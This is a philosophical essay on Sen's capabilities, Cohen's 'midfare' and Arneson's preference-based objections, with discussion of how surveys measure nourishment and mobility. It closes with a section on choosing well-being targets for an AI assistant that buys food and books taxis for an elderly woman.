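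Lowry (2018), in *Sen's Capability Critique*, makes a related point about Rawls, who assumed that citizens' physical needs and mental capacities fall within the normal range. Lowry argues that a theory has to be able to acknowledge an inequality before it can help us decide whether the inequality is unfair. He also thinks Sen's remarks about a public ranking are central to understanding Sen's disagreement with Rawls.

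Sen wanted the weights to come from public reasoning, not a philosopher's formula. Discussion could narrow the range. If housebound people persuaded the others that mobility matters more than they had supposed, and everyone settled on a weight between 0.55 and 0.65, Z would rank above Y. But housebound people are also the least likely to attend a public meeting. Others may ask for little because they have grown used to having little, which was Sen's own objection to relying on utility. So averaging what the participants want is not enough. They have to give reasons that the others can examine, and even then they may not agree.

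### Needs, tastes and a meal in Omsk

Cohen thought we can rank midfare states that meet needs "with some confidence" without asking about people's tastes. A man whose muscles are wasting from hunger is worse nourished than a man who has missed lunch, whatever either of them likes to eat. But Cohen thought the ranking of higher midfare states depends on utility. If one woman can ski and another can play chess well, we cannot say which of them is better off in this respect until we know what they enjoy or want.

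Arneson thinks that the value of any capability depends on what the person wants. He accepts Sen's criticism of Rawls, and he regards equality of capability as related to his own view, equal opportunity for welfare. But there are indefinitely many things a person can do or be, and equality of capability requires a way to add them up. His own capabilities might include trekking to the South Pole, eating at the most expensive restaurant in Omsk, and scratching his neighbour's dog exactly when it itches most. Arneson says that whether he has these "matters not one bit to me", because he does not want to do any of them and has no reason to expect he ever will.

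He then asks what makes some capabilities worth counting. If the answer is that people want them, equality of capability becomes a form of equal opportunity for welfare. To claim that a capability is valuable to someone who would not want it even on reflection, we need perfectionism, the view that some ways of living are better for people regardless of their wishes. Arneson thought in 1989 that nobody had adequately defended such a view and that it was indefensible.

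Arneson counts only the preferences a person would have after calm deliberation, with full information and no errors of reasoning. This makes his view more plausible than it first seems. On this view, a man who turns down a vaccine because he misunderstands what it does would still be better off with the capability to avoid the disease.

Sen replied that an index can depend partly on desires. Cohen added that desire should count for less as states become more basic. A simple formula for this, which neither of them used, sets the value of a state at sD + (1 − s)N, where D is how much the person wants the state, N is how much he needs it, and s is the weight given to desire. D and N both run from 0 to 10. The numbers below are only illustrative.

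| State | Need (N) | Share that depends on desire (s) | Value if he wants it very much (D = 10) | Value if he does not want it at all (D = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being nourished | 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 9 |
| Getting about town | 8 | 0.3 | 8.6 | 5.6 |
| Eating at the restaurant in Omsk | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

On this index, the ability to eat in Omsk is worth nothing to Arneson, as he says, but being nourished is worth 9 even to a man who does not want it. Arneson's examples show that desire must count for some states, which Sen and Cohen can accept. The examples do not show that desire is all that counts for every state, because they involve things nobody needs, such as a trek to the South Pole.

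Arneson would ask what justifies the 9. Anyone who places a high value on nourishment that a man would not want even after careful thought has accepted at least a modest form of perfectionism. That seems acceptable, and Arneson himself moved partway toward it. In a footnote he grants that a theory based on preferences probably needs an account of how people come to have healthy preferences, and that this account cannot itself be based on preferences. A girl who does not want to read may benefit from learning, because reading changes what she is able to want later. In a 1995 postscript, Arneson adds that the welfare he had in mind was objective, in that a person's actual beliefs, desires and values do not determine how well off he is.

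A welfarist can also say that basic states seem to depend so little on taste because nearly everyone wants them. Arneson observes that laws often cater to desires that are widespread and hard to change, and ignore those that are scattered and easy to change. The law protects people from the sight of public nudity, for example, but not of badly dressed strangers. To find out whether nourishment and mobility matter apart from desire, we have to look at unusual people who lack the desire or are content without the state. Sen's example is a cheerful man who cannot walk, and Cohen's is Tiny Tim, the disabled boy in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*. We think Tiny Tim should have a wheelchair even when we already know that he is happy. It is therefore unconvincing to say that egalitarians would give him one without asking how happy he was only because disabled people are usually unhappy and checking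 each case would cost too much.

Arneson's alternative does not remove the weighting problem either. He can let each person's own preferences set the weights, so nobody has to choose a public figure for w. Suppose Y cares only about food and Z only about mobility. By their own weights, Y scores 7 and Z scores 9. To conclude that Z is better off, we have to assume that a point on Y's scale is worth the same as a point on Z's, and we cannot establish that from their preferences. Arneson acknowledges that equality of welfare presupposes such comparisons between people.

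### When a public index blocks a trade

Kaplow (2007) raises a different objection, which applies even if everyone agrees on a public set of weights. In *Primary Goods, Capabilities, . . . Or Well-Being?*, he argues that when a theory measures people's situations by several means of fulfilment, it is generally possible to make everyone better off by departing from what the theory requires.

For example, say the public weight of nourishment is 2/3, and Priya and Tom each have 7 for nourishment and 5 for mobility. Priya values a point of each equally. Tom would want four points of mobility to make up for losing one of nourishment. They agree to trade some of Priya's food vouchers for some of Tom's travel vouchers.

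| | Before | After | Total by own weights | Total by public weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | (7, 5) | (6, 6.9) | Rises from 6.0 to 6.45 | Falls from 6.33 to 6.30 |
| Tom | (7, 5) | (8, 2.9) | Rises from 6.6 to 6.98 | Falls from 6.33 to 6.30 |

The trade leaves both better off by their own weights, and together they have as much nourishment as before and slightly less mobility. But an official who followed the public index would have to record a loss for each of them and, if the rules allowed, stop the trade. Kaplow points out that such results should trouble people who value freedom, autonomy or consent, as well as welfarists.

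Sen's incompleteness gives a partial answer. If the public agrees only on a weight between 0.6 and 0.8, Priya's change is a gain at 0.6 and a loss at 0.8, while Tom's is a loss at 0.6 and a gain at 0.8. The official then has no grounds for saying that the trade makes either of them worse off. Leaving some comparisons open gives people more room for their own judgements, but within limits. If Priya swapped one point of nourishment for one point of mobility, she would be worse off at every weight in the range.

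The rest of the answer depends on whether Priya's weights are a good guide to her well-being. She may value travel because she has found a job across town. Or she may be so used to going short of food so that her brothers can eat that she hardly thinks of her own hunger as a loss. In the second case, it is doubtful that the trade makes her better off, even though she agreed to it.

### Where basic midfare stops

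Cohen's point about sensitivity to desire suggests a way to tell how basic a state is. We can imagine a person's tastes changing while their body and surroundings stay the same, and ask how much the value of the state changes. The less it changes, the more basic the state. Being able to reach a shop or a clinic matters to almost anyone, but being able to run ten kilometres in forty minutes matters mainly to runners. Everyone needs enough protein to keep their muscles from wasting, but only some people want the extra that helps a bodybuilder. So "basic" applies to particular levels of nourishment and mobility more than to nourishment and mobility in general.

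Whether a state is basic can depend on a person's surroundings, though not on his tastes. In a village without written contracts, medicine labels or newspapers, a farmer may lose little by being unable to read. If he moves to a city, he will need to read to find work and take the right dose of a medicine, whatever his interests are.

Warmth is harder to classify. Cohen gives the example of poor people in Britain who are cold in winter. Some people need heavy sweaters and a lot of fuel to be as comfortable as others. Two pensioners in rooms at 16°C might both keep a normal body temperature, though one is miserable and the other hardly notices the cold. Cohen thinks the case for helping people with electricity bills rests partly on the discomfort itself. If so, we cannot rank the pensioners without asking how they feel, even though warmth is a basic need.

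Knowing that two states are both basic does not tell us how to weigh them against each other. Nourishment and mobility both meet needs, but Y and Z are still unranked. Cohen's confidence is justified when one person is ahead in every respect, or when the gap is very large, as between a starving man who can walk and a well-fed man with a stiff knee. It is not justified for every pair of people with unmet needs.

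The formula for desire and need also leaves a problem in comparing basic states with higher ones. A man who longs for the meal in Omsk gets a value of 10 from it, as much as another man gets from being nourished, but few people would conclude that the two have equally strong claims on public money. We could cap the value that desire alone can add, or say that needs come first. Cohen favours something like the second, since he calls basic midfare the "first priority of justice".

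### Access to advantage

Although Cohen gave basic midfare priority, he did not propose to equalise midfare. His reasons are clearest in the full version of his example of the patient who needs an expensive painkiller. The man's legs are paralysed, so he needs a wheelchair. He can move his arms better than most people can, but moving them causes pain afterwards, so he also needs the painkiller. Cohen thinks egalitarians would want to pay for both. The man's need for the wheelchair is a reason not to equalise only welfare, and his need for the painkiller is a reason not to equalise only resources.

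To explain why the pain is not a shortage of resources, Cohen distinguishes actions that are difficult from actions that are costly. Carrying a friend to Heathrow on the back of a bicycle would be extremely difficult for Cohen but not costly, because he would enjoy the challenge. Writing a cheque for £500 would be costly but not difficult. For the man in the example, moving his arms is costly because it causes him pain. A policy that equalised only midfare would provide the wheelchair but could ignore the pain.

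Lesser kinds of unhappiness can also give people a claim. Paul loves photography, which he cannot afford, and Fred loves fishing, which is cheap. Paul can afford to fish as easily as Fred, but he hates fishing and could not have helped hating it. Cohen would subsidise Paul's photography, even if Paul is healthy, well fed and mobile.

Cohen uses "advantage" for everything that counts in these cases. Anything that adds to a person's welfare is to his advantage, but so are other things, such as being able to walk. Cohen was not entirely happy with the word, because it often means being ahead of somebody else, a meaning he did not intend.

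Cohen would equalise access to advantage instead of advantage itself, because he thinks egalitarians should not compensate people for the results of their own choices. In his view, a person who could have avoided a disadvantage has no claim of justice to compensation, though there may be a case for charity. If he could not have avoided it but can overcome it now, he can ask for help with the cost of doing so. Suppose a man has a bad knee through no fault of his own. If £500 of physiotherapy would cure it, he can ask for the physiotherapy but not for a £3,000 stairlift. If the only cure were a £40,000 operation, he could ask for the stairlift.

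This is hard to reconcile with the priority of basic midfare. A man who loses the use of his legs through his own recklessness is badly off in a basic respect, but by Cohen's test he has no egalitarian claim to a wheelchair. Cohen never claimed that equality was the only value, so he can say that other values, such as compassion, may require us to give the man one. Many people would still find it odd if the first priority of justice did not cover him.

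Cohen preferred "access" to "opportunity" because he thought a weak or unintelligent person may have the same opportunities as others but be unable to use them well. That person has less access to valuable things, and Cohen believed egalitarians should care about this. But in the ordinary sense of the word, a baby kept warm by a padded suit has no access to warmth, because it cannot go and get it. Cohen therefore stipulated that a person has access to anything he actually has, and admitted that this use of the word may be unnatural. Under this stipulation, Amina, whose village the ministry sprayed, also has more access than Bisi.

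Such a broad view makes the weighting problem harder. Cohen takes from Dworkin the case of Jude, who had very modest desires until he read Hemingway and developed a wish to watch bullfights. Suppose that other people need an income of 100 to reach an average level of welfare, while Jude needed 50 before he read Hemingway and needs 70 now. Equal opportunity for welfare would keep him at 50, because he chose to acquire the new taste, and equal resources would give him 100. Cohen rejects both. He thinks Jude can have the money to go to Spain, but should accept somewhat less than others because he gets so much welfare out of what he has. That suggests an income of at least 70 and less than 100, but Cohen has no rule for choosing a figure in that range.

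Cohen said that he was not comfortable with his victory in Jude's case, because it exploited the "unlovely heterogeneity" of his idea of advantage, and he hoped that someone would find a more fundamental measure. He also had nothing systematic to say about comparing people's overall positions. He suggested starting with Sen's work on how to rank capability sets, and thought the two problems might turn out to be the same.

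Sen thought that access to advantage was close to his idea of well-being freedom, a person's freedom to achieve well-being. Arneson uses the same phrase for a person's capabilities to function. The resemblance is strong, since both Sen and Cohen count happiness and freedom from pain, and both consider what people can have as well as what they do have. Cohen also stretches the word "access" to cover benefits that people neither choose nor control, much as he accused Sen of stretching "freedom". But he says so, and his argument doesn't depend on readers admiring access as such. If Amina's sleeping baby is free from malaria, Cohen can count that as an advantage she has without saying that it makes her any freer.

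## Whether basic midfare is concrete and uncontroversial

Cohen calls basic midfare the first priority of justice, and this is easier to accept if people can recognise when someone lacks it. They often can. Two people who disagree about what makes a life go well can usually agree that a man with wasted muscles needs food. But a fact can be easy to establish and still be disputed in other ways. Anyone can check whether a man is married, for example, while people disagree about whether marriage is good for him. For basic states such as nourishment and mobility, there are four things to find out:

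1. whether other people can observe that someone is in the state
2. whether people agree that the state is good
3. whether they agree on how much of it is enough
4. whether theories of well-being agree on why it matters.

### Why it is good to be nourished

Suppose Ben, who carries bricks and gets 600 kcal a day less than his body needs, starts to receive the missing food. To a hedonist, the food raises his welfare by making him less tired and letting him enjoy his days more. To a preference theorist, it gives him something he wanted and the strength to get other things. On most objective-list theories, his better health is itself part of his welfare.

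The three theories agree about Ben and nearly everyone else who is short of food, because hunger hurts, nearly everyone wants to avoid it, and most lists of objective goods include health. But they disagree about some cases.

Suppose a monk fasts for a month and grows thin. To a hedonist, the fast is good for him if his serenity outweighs his hunger and weakness. To a preference theorist, it depends on whether he would still choose the fast after careful thought. An objective-list theorist will count the loss of health against the fast, but may count its religious value in its favour. The legal philosopher John Finnis, for example, includes both life and religion among the basic goods.

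A woman who refuses a blood transfusion for religious reasons is a harder case, since she may die. If she knows all the medical facts and still refuses, a theory based on informed preferences gives little reason to think that the transfusion would be good for her. A hedonist will probably disagree, because the transfusion would give the woman many enjoyable years, unless guilt spoiled them.

The theories also disagree about a patient who will never regain consciousness and is fed through a tube. Her weight is normal, and her body absorbs what it needs. A hedonist will say that being nourished does her no good. On a preference theory, whether it does depends on what she wanted before she fell ill, and on an objective list theory, it may have a little value as bodily health.

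In all three cases a doctor can measure the person's condition, so the dispute is only about its value. Few people who are short of food or medicine are in situations like these. A more common difficulty is that the theories can agree that someone gains but disagree about how much. Ben was already fairly content with his meals, so a hedonist might think that the extra food does him only a little good and that the money would do more for a well-fed woman with depression. An objective-list theorist might think the money does more good when spent on Ben's food.

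### Measures that lean on no theory

Taylor (2015), in *The markers of wellbeing*, argues that governments can measure well-being without settling these disagreements. He calls something a marker of well-being if, on every mainstream theory, it is part of well-being, reliably produces it, or reliably indicates it. Theories can include the same marker for different reasons. The theories he counts as mainstream are hedonism, life-satisfaction theories, preference theories, objective lists, and neo-Aristotelian theories, on which well-being consists in developing and exercising human capacities.

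Taylor considers happiness and health the two most secure markers, and he includes adequate nutrition in health. His list of nine also contains adequate income, so it covers goods, midfare and utility. The fact that every theory accepts nourishment as a marker is therefore no reason to measure midfare instead of happiness. Someone who prefers midfare needs another argument, such as Sen's point that people who expect little can be content with very little.

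Taylor requires only that a marker accompany well-being most of the time and in a variety of contexts. He advises officials to find out why a marker usually accompanies well-being, and to pay special attention to cases where that reason is missing. Nourishment usually accompanies well-being mainly because hunger hurts and people need strength to do what they want. Neither reason applies to the patient who will never wake up.

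Taylor also distinguishes measuring a marker of well-being from trying to increase the marker. Suppose that people who smile often tend to be doing well, but that smiling itself does nothing for them. A survey could usefully count smiles, but a government wouldn't make people better off by giving them a drug that made them smile. Nourishment is a better target than smiling because, on the main theories, it either causes well-being or is part of it.

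In *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy*, Hersch doubts that governments can do without a theory of well-being. He thinks a theory-free account would have to cover well-being as a whole, give useful guidance, and not rely on any such theory, and he argues that every attempt so far has failed to do at least one of these. Someone who divides a national budget between health, education and defence has to compare what each adds to people's lives. We can't make that comparison with a list of markers, just as we can't use one to decide whether to spend money on Ben's food or on treating the woman with depression.

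Hersch accepts that where all the main theories agree, any of them will give the right answer, and he concludes that a theory-free method is redundant there. That does not seem to follow. If an official does not want to impose her own view of the good life on other people, it helps her to know that the case for feeding Ben does not depend on that view. The method is useful for the modest purpose that basic midfare has to serve, though it cannot tell her how much to spend.

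Others share Hersch's doubts. *Theories of well-being and well-being policy* argues that policy makers often have to rely on a specific theory and should say which one. Fabian, Alexandrova and colleagues (2024), in *Wellbeing public policy needs more theory*, support directing policy at well-being but find the evidence for such policies deficient because it lacks theory.

Hersch's solution is a compromise between the main theories. For policy purposes, he would count something as part of well-being only if the person experiences it, endorses it, and is not deceived about it. He does not claim that this is what well-being really is. The compromise excludes much of basic midfare. If a woman's iron stores are falling and she has not noticed, her experience has not changed yet. A baby who screams while her parents put her into a padded suit does not endorse it. Hersch himself remarks that we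 ordinarily think something can be good for children without their wanting it.

The philosopher Anna Alexandrova recommends a middle way between a general theory and no theory. CRASSH's *Anna Alexandrova on measuring well being and alternatives to technocracy* explains that she looks for theories of well-being for a particular kind of person in a particular context, such as children or patients in palliative care. This suits nourishment well. A two-year-old who stops gaining weight needs help, whatever theory of well-being is correct. A man in the last days of cancer will lose weight too, but feeding him through a tube may only add to his discomfort.

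### How surveys count the undernourished

A nurse can weigh a child and measure her height in a few minutes, without asking how she feels. Most surveys judge whether the results are low by using the growth standards that the World Health Organization (WHO) published in 2006. Its researchers measured about 8,500 children in Brazil, Ghana, India, Norway, Oman and the United States who grew up in good conditions, with mothers who breastfed them and did not smoke. Differences between the six places accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in the children's length, while differences between individual children accounted for about 70 per cent. The WHO therefore uses one standard for children everywhere.

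A child's score is her height minus the median for her age and sex, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely healthy children's heights spread around the median. A child who scores below −2 is stunted. In the WHO standard, the median height for boys on their fifth birthday is 110.0 cm, and the cut-off for stunting is 100.7 cm. A boy of 102 cm scores about −1.7, so he is not stunted, although he is 8 cm shorter than the median. Wasting means a score below −2 for weight relative to height, and usually indicates that a child has lost weight recently. Underweight means a score below −2 for weight relative to age.

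UNICEF/WHO/World Bank Group's *Levels and trends in child malnutrition* (2025) estimates that 150.2 million children under five worldwide, or 23.2 per cent, were stunted in 2024, and that 42.8 million, or 6.6 per cent, were wasted. Some healthy children are simply short, and about 2.3 per cent of a healthy population would score below −2 and count as stunted. The stunting rate is ten times that, so most stunted children must be short for some other reason.

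The cut-off is a statistical convention, and no particular harm begins at 100.7 cm. Suppose that poor food and repeated infections made every child in a healthy population one standard deviation shorter, which at five years is between 4 and 5 cm. About 16 per cent would then score below −2, and a survey would count the other 84 per cent as not stunted, although their growth had been reduced too.

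The global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) combines nutrition with nine other indicators, such as schooling and safe drinking water. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes it with a research centre at Oxford. Alkire, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *The global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) 2025*, set out these cut-offs for nutrition:

| Age | Who counts as undernourished |
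|---|---|
| Under 5 | A child who is stunted or underweight |
| 5 to 19 | A person whose body mass index is more than two standard deviations below the median for their age |
| 20 to 70 | An adult whose body mass index is below 18.5 |

Body mass index is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. A man 1.70 m tall has a value below 18.5 if he weighs less than about 53.5 kg. The index leaves out people over 70 because changes in bone density make their body mass harder to interpret.

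If one member of a household is undernourished, the MPI counts everyone in it as deprived in nutrition. A well-fed father whose daughter is stunted therefore has the same nutrition score as she does. Alkire and colleagues explain that the data required this rule and accept that it hides inequality within households.

The opposite mistake occurs when a household has nobody whom the survey measures, because the MPI counts such households as not deprived. UNICEF's household surveys, which supply the data for 51 of the 109 countries in the 2025 edition, nearly always measure only children under five. Two thin adults who live alone in one of those countries count as adequately nourished without being weighed. So the official figures can be wrong about a person's nourishment even when it is easy to observe.

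Nutrition has a weight of one-sixth in the MPI, and a person counts as poor only if the weights of their deprivations add up to at least one-third. Someone who is undernourished but not deprived in anything else is therefore not poor by this measure. According to Dehingia (2025), in *Global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) 2025*, about 635 million of the 1,148 million poor people lived in a household with at least one undernourished member, so the number of undernourished people in those households must be smaller.

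UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) counts 1.2 billion poor people in 108 countries, or 18.9 per cent of their population. It reports a rise of 51.5 million, the first since the index began in 2010. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) attributes 15.8 million of that rise to revised population estimates in 95 countries that had no new survey. That part of the rise is not evidence of any change in how well people in those countries are fed.

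### Small but healthy

In 1982 the American economist David Seckler argued that most people whom surveys classed as malnourished were "small but healthy". He meant people who were short for their age but had a normal weight for their height. In his view their bodies had adapted to limited food by growing less, and up to a point this did them no harm. He thought governments should concentrate on people who were wasted or ill.

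If Seckler was right, much of what growth surveys measure is not bad midfare. He disputed where undernourishment begins, not the value of nourishment or the accuracy of scales and height boards.

Seckler's critics replied that shortness among the poor is a symptom. The nutritionist Reynaldo Martorell pointed out that the poor diets and infections that slow a child's growth also cause other damage at the same age. Women who were stunted as children have more difficult births and smaller babies. George Beaton, a Canadian nutritionist, thought the harm might come from becoming small and not from being small, so people were asking the wrong question. The Indian nutritionist C. Gopalan objected that Seckler's view would mean accepting a lower standard of growth for the poor than for the rich.

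A trial in Guatemala supports the critics. Between 1969 and 1977, researchers gave children in two villages a nutritious drink called atole, and children in two other villages a drink with less energy and no protein. John Hoddinott and colleagues traced the children as adults and reported in 2008 that men who had received atole during their first two years earned about 46 per cent more an hour than men from the other two villages. The difference did not appear among women, and with only four villages, something else about the atole villages might explain part of it. Still, the result suggests that poor nutrition in early childhood can lower adult earnings as well as height.

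The trial does not show that being short is itself a harm. Some people are short because their parents are, and they are no worse off for it. In Taylor's terms, height is an indicator of nourishment in childhood. A doctor who gave growth hormone to a badly fed boy might make him taller without making him better nourished. Seckler was therefore right that a small body is not bad in itself, but he had little reason to assume that most small people in a poor village were healthy.

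### Eating less in India

A different threshold, for calories, caused problems in India. In 2009 the economists Angus Deaton and Jean Drèze showed that average consumption in the countryside fell from about 2,240 kcal a day in 1983 to about 2,050 in 2004–05, although average incomes rose. The official poverty line originally assumed that people needed 2,400 kcal a day in the countryside and 2,100 in towns. By that standard, about three-quarters of the population lived in households that ate too little.

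The economist Utsa Patnaik took the fall in calories as evidence that poor people were getting hungrier. Deaton and Drèze tentatively suggested another explanation. People may have needed fewer calories than their parents did, because machines, bicycles and piped water reduced their heavy work, and because less diarrhoea meant that their bodies kept more of what they ate. Deaton and Drèze did not conclude that Indians were well fed. They pointed out that Indian children and adults were among the shortest and thinnest in the world, and that this was improving only slowly.

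Both sides cared about nourishment and largely accepted the same food figures. They disagreed because calories measure goods, while the need for calories varies with work and illness. A bricklayer who eats 300 kcal a day less after buying a hoist may be as well nourished as before, but he will lose weight if he eats 300 kcal less because food has become more expensive. His average intake falls by the same amount in both cases, so someone has to weigh him to tell them apart.

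The same caution applies to two newer figures, neither of which comes from examining people's bodies. According to NDTV's *India's undernourished population falls but cost of food big challenge* (2026), five United Nations agencies estimate that the number of undernourished people in India has fallen by about 42 per cent over 20 years, while some 520 million people still cannot afford a healthy diet. The agencies calculate undernourishment by comparing estimates of the food people consume with estimates of the energy they need, whereas the 520 million figure is based on incomes and prices. Both can be correct, because people can get enough energy from rice and oil while fruit, lentils and milk remain too expensive for them.

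Agreement on thresholds is therefore limited. Nobody in these disputes doubted that a child with a weight-for-height score below −3 is in danger, but they disagreed about people with moderate shortfalls, who are far more numerous.

### Walking and getting about

For mobility, it is less clear what to observe, because someone who cannot walk may have no trouble getting about. Marta and Elsa both lost the use of their legs in accidents, and both are skilled with a wheelchair. Marta lives in a flat town with ramps and lifts, and travels to work by herself. Elsa lives on the third floor of a building without a lift, and leaves home about once a month, when her sons carry her down.

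The Washington Group on Disability Statistics, which the United Nations set up in 2001, wrote six short questions for use in censuses. One is "Do you have difficulty walking or climbing steps?" The possible answers are no difficulty, some difficulty, a lot of difficulty, and cannot do it at all. Marta and Elsa both have to choose the last. People answer the questions about sight and hearing according to how well they see with their glasses or hear with their hearing aids, but the question about walking does not mention wheelchairs. So a short-sighted woman with good glasses reports no difficulty seeing, while Marta, who manages just as well with her equipment, counts as disabled.

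This makes sense because the Group wanted to identify people at risk of exclusion, so that governments could check, for example, whether they were as likely as others to have a job. If a census classed Marta as having no difficulty because she had managed to get to work, it would count only people who had managed less well as disabled, and the comparison would be misleading.

The WHO's International Classification of Functioning, Disability and Health, also from 2001, distinguishes capacity from performance, which the census question conflates. Capacity is what a person can do in a standard environment, such as a test room, and performance is what she does where she lives. Assessors rate each from 0 (no difficulty) to 4 (complete difficulty). For moving around outdoors, Marta and Elsa would each score 4 for capacity without equipment, but for performance Marta might score 0 and Elsa 3 or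 4.

The EQ-5D is a health questionnaire that researchers use to compare the benefits of medical treatments. Patients describe their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression on the day they fill it in. For mobility, the original version let patients say that they had no problems in walking about, had some problems, or were confined to bed. None of these fitted Marta. The choice made a large difference to the score, which is 1 for full health and 0 for being dead. In the values that researchers at York derived for Britain, some problems with walking scored 0.85 and being confined to bed scored 0.336, if the person had no other problems.

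A newer version has five levels and includes "I am unable to walk about". Under the values Nancy Devlin and colleagues published for England in 2018, this answer gives Marta a score of 0.726 if she has no other problems, so ten years in her state are worth about as much as 7.3 years in full health. Elsa would give the same answer about walking, but she might also report severe problems with her usual activities, which would lower her score to 0.564.

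| | Marta | Elsa |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Group: walking or climbing steps | Cannot do at all | Cannot do at all |
| WHO: capacity to move around outdoors without equipment | 4 | 4 |
| WHO: performance in moving around outdoors | 0 | 3 or 4 |
| EQ-5D, newer version: mobility | Unable to walk about | Unable to walk about |
| EQ-5D, newer version: overall value for England | 0.726 | 0.564 |

The answers about walking and the WHO's capacity score concern bodily abilities, which belong to midfare insofar as goods help produce them. Because they leave out the wheelchair, they miss most of what goods do for Marta's mobility. The performance score includes the wheelchair and comes closest to what Cohen meant by asking what goods do for people.

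None of these measures quite captures capability in Sen's sense. Capacity is measured in a test room, which leaves out obstacles such as stairs without a lift. Performance reflects those obstacles, but it also depends on what people choose to do. Suppose Nina has the same injury and lives in Marta's town, but likes to stay at home and paint. An assessor who recorded only how often she went out would give her the same score as Elsa, although Nina could leave whenever she liked. She differs from Elsa as someone who fasts differs from someone who starves. To find out about capability, an interviewer would have to ask something like "Could you get to the shops on your own tomorrow if you wanted to?"

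Utility enters the EQ-5D in two ways. Pain and anxiety are largely matters of how a person feels, and the overall score depends on other people's preferences. Devlin and colleagues had about 1,000 members of the public, most of whom could walk, choose between imaginary states of health. If Marta would give up hardly any of her remaining years to walk again, 0.726 is too low as a measure of her own preferences.

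Two chapters in *The Quality of Life*, the volume that contains Cohen's paper, deal with measures of this kind. In one, the sociologist Robert Erikson describes the surveys of living conditions that Swedish researchers began in 1968. Interviewers asked, for instance, whether people could walk 100 metres and what symptoms of illness they had. The researchers preferred such facts to questions about satisfaction, because satisfaction depends on what people have come to expect. Marta and Elsa would both have to answer that they could not walk 100 metres.

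The Swedish researchers also collected facts about income, housing, education and friends, and reported them separately instead of combining them in one index. They regarded all of these as resources that people use to direct their own lives. Their surveys therefore cover both goods and midfare, and their reason for including health is close to the emphasis on control that Cohen criticised in Sen. One can use their data on who can walk without accepting that reason.

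In his work on measuring quality of life in health care, the American philosopher Dan Brock distinguished functions that people need for almost any plan of life, such as moving about, from functions that matter only to people with particular plans, such as a pianist's control of her fingers. This supports treating mobility as basic. Brock also noted that people who become disabled may change their plans and be about as satisfied as before, even though they have fewer opportunities.

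Taylor discusses the same kind of adaptation, observing that people sometimes achieve a high level of well-being despite a disability. When they do, the theories of well-being differ more about mobility than about food. A hedonist may think that Elsa, like Sen's cheerful man, has lost little if she is happy. Martha Nussbaum, whose list of central capabilities includes being able to move freely from place to place, would disagree.

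People also disagree about whether it is better to be able to walk. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues in *The Minority Body* that a physical disability makes a person different but not, in itself, worse off, and that much of the disadvantage comes from how society treats disabled people. Many of her critics think that losing an ability is normally bad even in a fair society. But both sides can agree that Elsa should have a lift. If we define basic midfare as getting about instead of walking, we can avoid most of this dispute and also count Marta's success correctly.

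Defining mobility this way makes the threshold harder to set, because mobility no longer depends only on a person's legs. The Washington Group recommends counting people as disabled if they have at least a lot of difficulty in one of its six areas, and including people with some difficulty would add many more. Neither threshold settles how far people should be able to travel. Someone in a town who can reach a shop, a clinic and her friends has enough mobility for most purposes, but a farmer may need to travel 10 km to reach the same kinds of places.

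| | Nourishment | Mobility |
|---|---|---|
| Can others observe it? | Yes, by weighing and measuring people, but a shortage of iron needs a blood test, and many surveys examine only young children | Yes, but one has to look at equipment and surroundings as well as the body |
| Do people agree that it is good? | Nearly always, with exceptions such as religious fasts and dying patients | They agree about getting about, but not about whether it is worse to be unable to walk |
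| Do they agree on how much is enough? | For severe shortages, but not for moderate shortness or calorie intake | When a person is stuck at home against her will, but not on how far she should be able to go |
| Do theories of well-being agree on why it matters? | No, but in ordinary cases they agree that more food is good for a hungry person | No, and they differ more about how much a person loses, because some people adapt |

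## Midfare as a target for an AI system

Surveys only describe people's nourishment and mobility, but an AI assistant that can order groceries and book taxis could change them, so somebody has to decide what it should aim at. Nourishment and mobility look like good targets because other people can check them and most theories of well-being favour them in ordinary cases. Whether they are good targets depends on how people use them.

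### Objectives, scores and floors

A target for an AI system can be an objective, a score or a floor. An objective is something the system tries to increase. Developers can build it in through training, which makes highly rated outputs more likely, or a user can state it in an instruction. A score is a measure people use to judge the system afterwards. A floor is a level below which the system must not let something fall, whatever else it does. For example, a government could tell hospitals to make emergency department waits as short as possible, judge them by their average wait at the end of the year, or only require that nobody wait more than four hours.

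For each use, somebody has to choose the states, measure them, weigh them against one another and get the person's permission. The requirements differ.

| Use | States | Measure | Weights | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Nearly everything that matters in the part of life the system runs | Frequent, and hard to raise by a trick | Needed for every trade-off | To steer the person's life and to watch her |
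| Score | Those the system could have affected | Accurate over months, with a comparison group | Needed only for a single total | To collect and share the results |
| Floor | A few whose loss is serious | Reliable near the cut-off | Needed only when there is too little money or time to stay above every floor | To act in an agreed way when a state falls too low |

Training on midfare is difficult in practice. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that the outcomes people care about arrive late and are hard to observe, so developers train on quicker substitutes such as approval. If a man gains a kilogram over two months in which an assistant sent him three hundred messages, nobody can tell which messages helped. Scoring the assistant on midfare avoids this difficulty because the score covers the two months as a whole. But he might have gained the kilogram anyway, so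 a researcher also needs to compare him with similar people who had no assistant.

### Agnes's food and taxis

Agnes is 79, lives alone outside a small town and no longer drives. An assistant on her phone manages £90 a week for food and transport, and a return taxi to town costs £12. She is religious and sometimes fasts for a day. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) discuss a similar case of an older adult who finds it harder to plan meals, keep to a budget and avoid buying the same thing twice.

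Suppose that, in a week when Agnes does not fast, the assistant can spend the money in four ways.

| Plan | Days she eats enough | Outings she takes | What she could have had | Her average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £90 of tins and dry food | 5 | 0 | Enough food for 5 days, no outings | 3.0 |
| £78 of cakes and other favourites, one taxi | 3 | 1 | Enough food for 3 days, 1 outing | 4.8 |
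| £50 of cooked meals, three taxis | 7 | 3 | Enough food for 7 days, 3 outings | 3.9 |
| £42 of ingredients, £48 of taxi credit | 4 | 1 | Enough food for 7 days, 4 outings | 4.1 |

If the target is a full larder, the assistant buys the tins. A taxi ride does not count towards the target because it adds nothing to the larder. Agnes has arthritis and cannot open some of the tins, so she eats enough on only five days. Those tins still count towards the target as much as any others.

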